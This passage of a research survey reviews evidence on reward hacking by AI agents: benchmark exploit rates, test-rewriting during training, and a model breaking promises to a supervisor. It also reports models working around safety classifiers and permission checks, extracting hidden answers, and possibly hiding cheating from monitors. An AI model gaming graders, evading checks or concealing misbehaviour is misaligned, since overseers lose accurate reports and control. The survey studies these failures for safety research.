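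Thaman scores correctness and cheating separately, so the copied identifiers count as both correct and an exploit. A program checks the log of commands and file accesses against fixed rules for six kinds of exploit, such as tampering with the grader or faking an earlier step. In a manual check, 47 of 50 flagged runs were real exploits, and none of 50 unflagged runs contained one. However, the sample is small enough that the second result is compatible with missed exploits in up to about 6% of unflagged runs, which is more than the exploit rate measured for most of the models.

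For nine of the 13 models, all from 2024 or 2025, the table shows the share of runs that contained an exploit. The hard variants have the same loopholes but take more work to solve honestly, with a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12.

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard variants |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
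| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models cheated more on the hard variants. The increase for each of the two Claude 4.5 models is too small to be significant by itself, but the overall pattern is clear. A model that never cheats on easy tasks may still cheat on harder ones. Cheating also rose sharply in five-step chains. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the agent cannot see, so the agent can no longer confirm that its work is right.

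Thaman then closed many of the loopholes by hiding the grader's files, randomising intermediate outputs, verifying each step and running a stricter grader outside the agent's reach. Exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, while task success hardly changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after). The strict grader was the most effective single measure and cut exploits to 3.8%. (The starting figure of 6.5% is an average over all models and tasks, but the 13 standard rates average only 4.6%, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

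This is an easy and useful protection for anyone who runs such agents. It provides little evidence about whether the agents became more honest, because an agent cannot copy from a file that is no longer there.

### Does reinforcement learning cause it?

The main evidence in Thaman's paper is the difference in cheating rates between the two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1-Zero. They share an architecture and initial training on text, but V3's later training relied mainly on worked examples, while R1-Zero's consisted of reinforcement learning. V3 cheated in 0.6% of runs (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%).

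Chance cannot explain a gap that large, but something other than reinforcement learning might. R1-Zero skipped the training on examples, where a model normally learns what a user expects of it, and the gap might come as much from that omission as from reinforcement learning. V3 also had some reinforcement learning. Thaman accepts that this is an observational comparison of one pair of models and claims only an association.

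The breakdown by task family adds less support than it seems to. The paper reports V3 rates between 0.4% and 0.8% in all four families. With about 240 separate steps and 35 chains per model, each family has around 69 scored runs, so a single exploit would give a rate of 1.4%. The paper does not explain how it calculated the lower rates.

Thaman also points out that at all four developers, the model that relied more on reinforcement learning for reasoning cheated more. At OpenAI, the cheating rate was 0.9% for GPT-4o and 11.8% for o3. The Anthropic comparison, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the newer Sonnet 4.5, is less convincing because Sonnet 4.5 also had reinforcement learning and never cheated on the standard tasks. If reinforcement learning raises the rate, other parts of training can evidently lower it.

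Experiments that train a model and watch it change are better evidence of cause. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems and gave them permission to rewrite the function that tested their answers. Neither prompt suggested doing so. The same pattern appeared in both models with five random seeds each:

1. For about ten training steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but they wrote real tests that their own solutions then failed.
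2. For the next 15 steps or so, they mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success.
3. They then went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing them with print statements that always passed, and this soon dominated.

When given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never reached the third stage, although Llama did. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update. The lower the limit, the sooner successful cheating took over. This shows that reinforcement learning can cause reward hacking outside the DeepSeek family, at least when cheating earns reward and honest solutions rarely do. But the models were already trying to rewrite the tests at the first step, so training made an existing behaviour successful and frequent.

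Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, followed a much larger model through its training and measured its reward-seeking, the degree to which a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The difficulty is the same as in CoinRun, since a model whose goal is to please the grader behaves identically to one whose goal is to do what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior.

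Their solution is to separate the two goals by changing what the model believes. They fine-tune one copy on invented documents, such as news articles and memos, according to which the grader prefers f and the company's leadership prefers the opposite. A second copy gets documents with the preferences swapped. If R is the rate at which a copy does f, the measure is

R(grader wants f, leadership does not) − R(leadership wants f, grader does not).

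A positive value means the model sides with the grader. The researchers first tested this measure on models they had trained to please a known party, and it identified that party in most cases.

They then applied it to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities training run without safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds it needs the tool to finish the job. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

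The grader's influence also grew on average across 14 coding tests involving harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, while the outcomes of conflicts between other parties changed comparatively little. However, the evidence for an increase was mixed on two of the four main tests.

This comparison uses snapshots of the same model, so it avoids the main weakness of the DeepSeek comparison. However, it covers only one training run, and the snapshots are not the o3 that OpenAI released. Reward-seeking also differs from cheating, although the two seem to be related. In models that another organisation had trained to cheat on coding tests, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points instead of 33 for gpt-oss-120b, and 15 instead of 2 for Kimi K2.5.

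Together, these studies make it likely that reinforcement learning on exploitable rewards increases reward hacking. They do not support treating the 13.3-percentage-point gap between the DeepSeek models as the general size of the effect.

### Why rates from different tests cannot be pooled

Figures for the models of 2026 range from almost nothing to nearly half:

| Source and test | Model | Rate |
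|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, monitoring of internal use | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Below 0.01% of completions |
| Anthropic, impossible coding problems | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% |
| OpenAI, difficult or impossible tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards | 48% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 0% |

The first row, from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), covers cases where the model worked around a safety classifier or a permission check, or started helper agents with those checks turned off. The figures for impossible problems come from a summary of an earlier Anthropic card, *Reward Hacking*. OpenAI counts cases where the model went beyond its authorised target.

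Much of the difference comes from how often a model has the chance to cheat. An agent can pass an impossible task only by cheating, so the incentive is always present, whereas most ordinary requests offer nothing to exploit. If a model exploits one loophole in ten, it will cheat on 10% of tasks in a test where every task has a loophole, but on only 0.01% of ordinary completions if one in a thousand has a loophole. Researchers should therefore report how often cheating was possible and whether an honest solution existed.

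Interpreting a reported rate also requires knowing its unit and the number of runs. A long job can take hundreds of completions, and a rate of 0.01% per completion would amount to about 2% per job of 200 completions if the incidents were independent. Even zero exploits in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 0.3%. OpenAI cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish that Astra is reliable in other settings.

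Instructions also change how often the models cheat. When the prompt told them not to cheat on the impossible coding problems, Mythos Preview's rate fell to 20.0%, but Opus 4.6's fell only to 37.5%. On impossible tasks in a graphical interface, the same kind of instruction lowered Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, while Opus 4.6's rose from 24.0% to 31.6%.

An estimate of a model's capability can depend heavily on how evaluators score cheating. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if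 it counts as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these estimates a robust measurement.

For reasons like these, Ulurmak and Kurban did not calculate a combined rate in their survey. They recorded each result with its test conditions and made only a narrower claim where those were missing.

Even a well-documented rate of reward hacking does not show whether an agent would keep cheating after the loophole was closed. The agent in Thaman's log task solved it honestly when the grader's files were hidden, which suggests that its cheating was opportunistic. An agent that searched for another way to cheat would be more worrying. To distinguish the two, a benchmark must repeat the test with the original loophole closed and a different one open.

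Closing loopholes during training risks teaching a model to hide its cheating instead of giving it up. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It added that a later model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. Astra's 0% could mean that it cheats less or that it hides its cheating better. OpenAI found Astra better aligned than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of 54,000 coding tasks, but also less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning.
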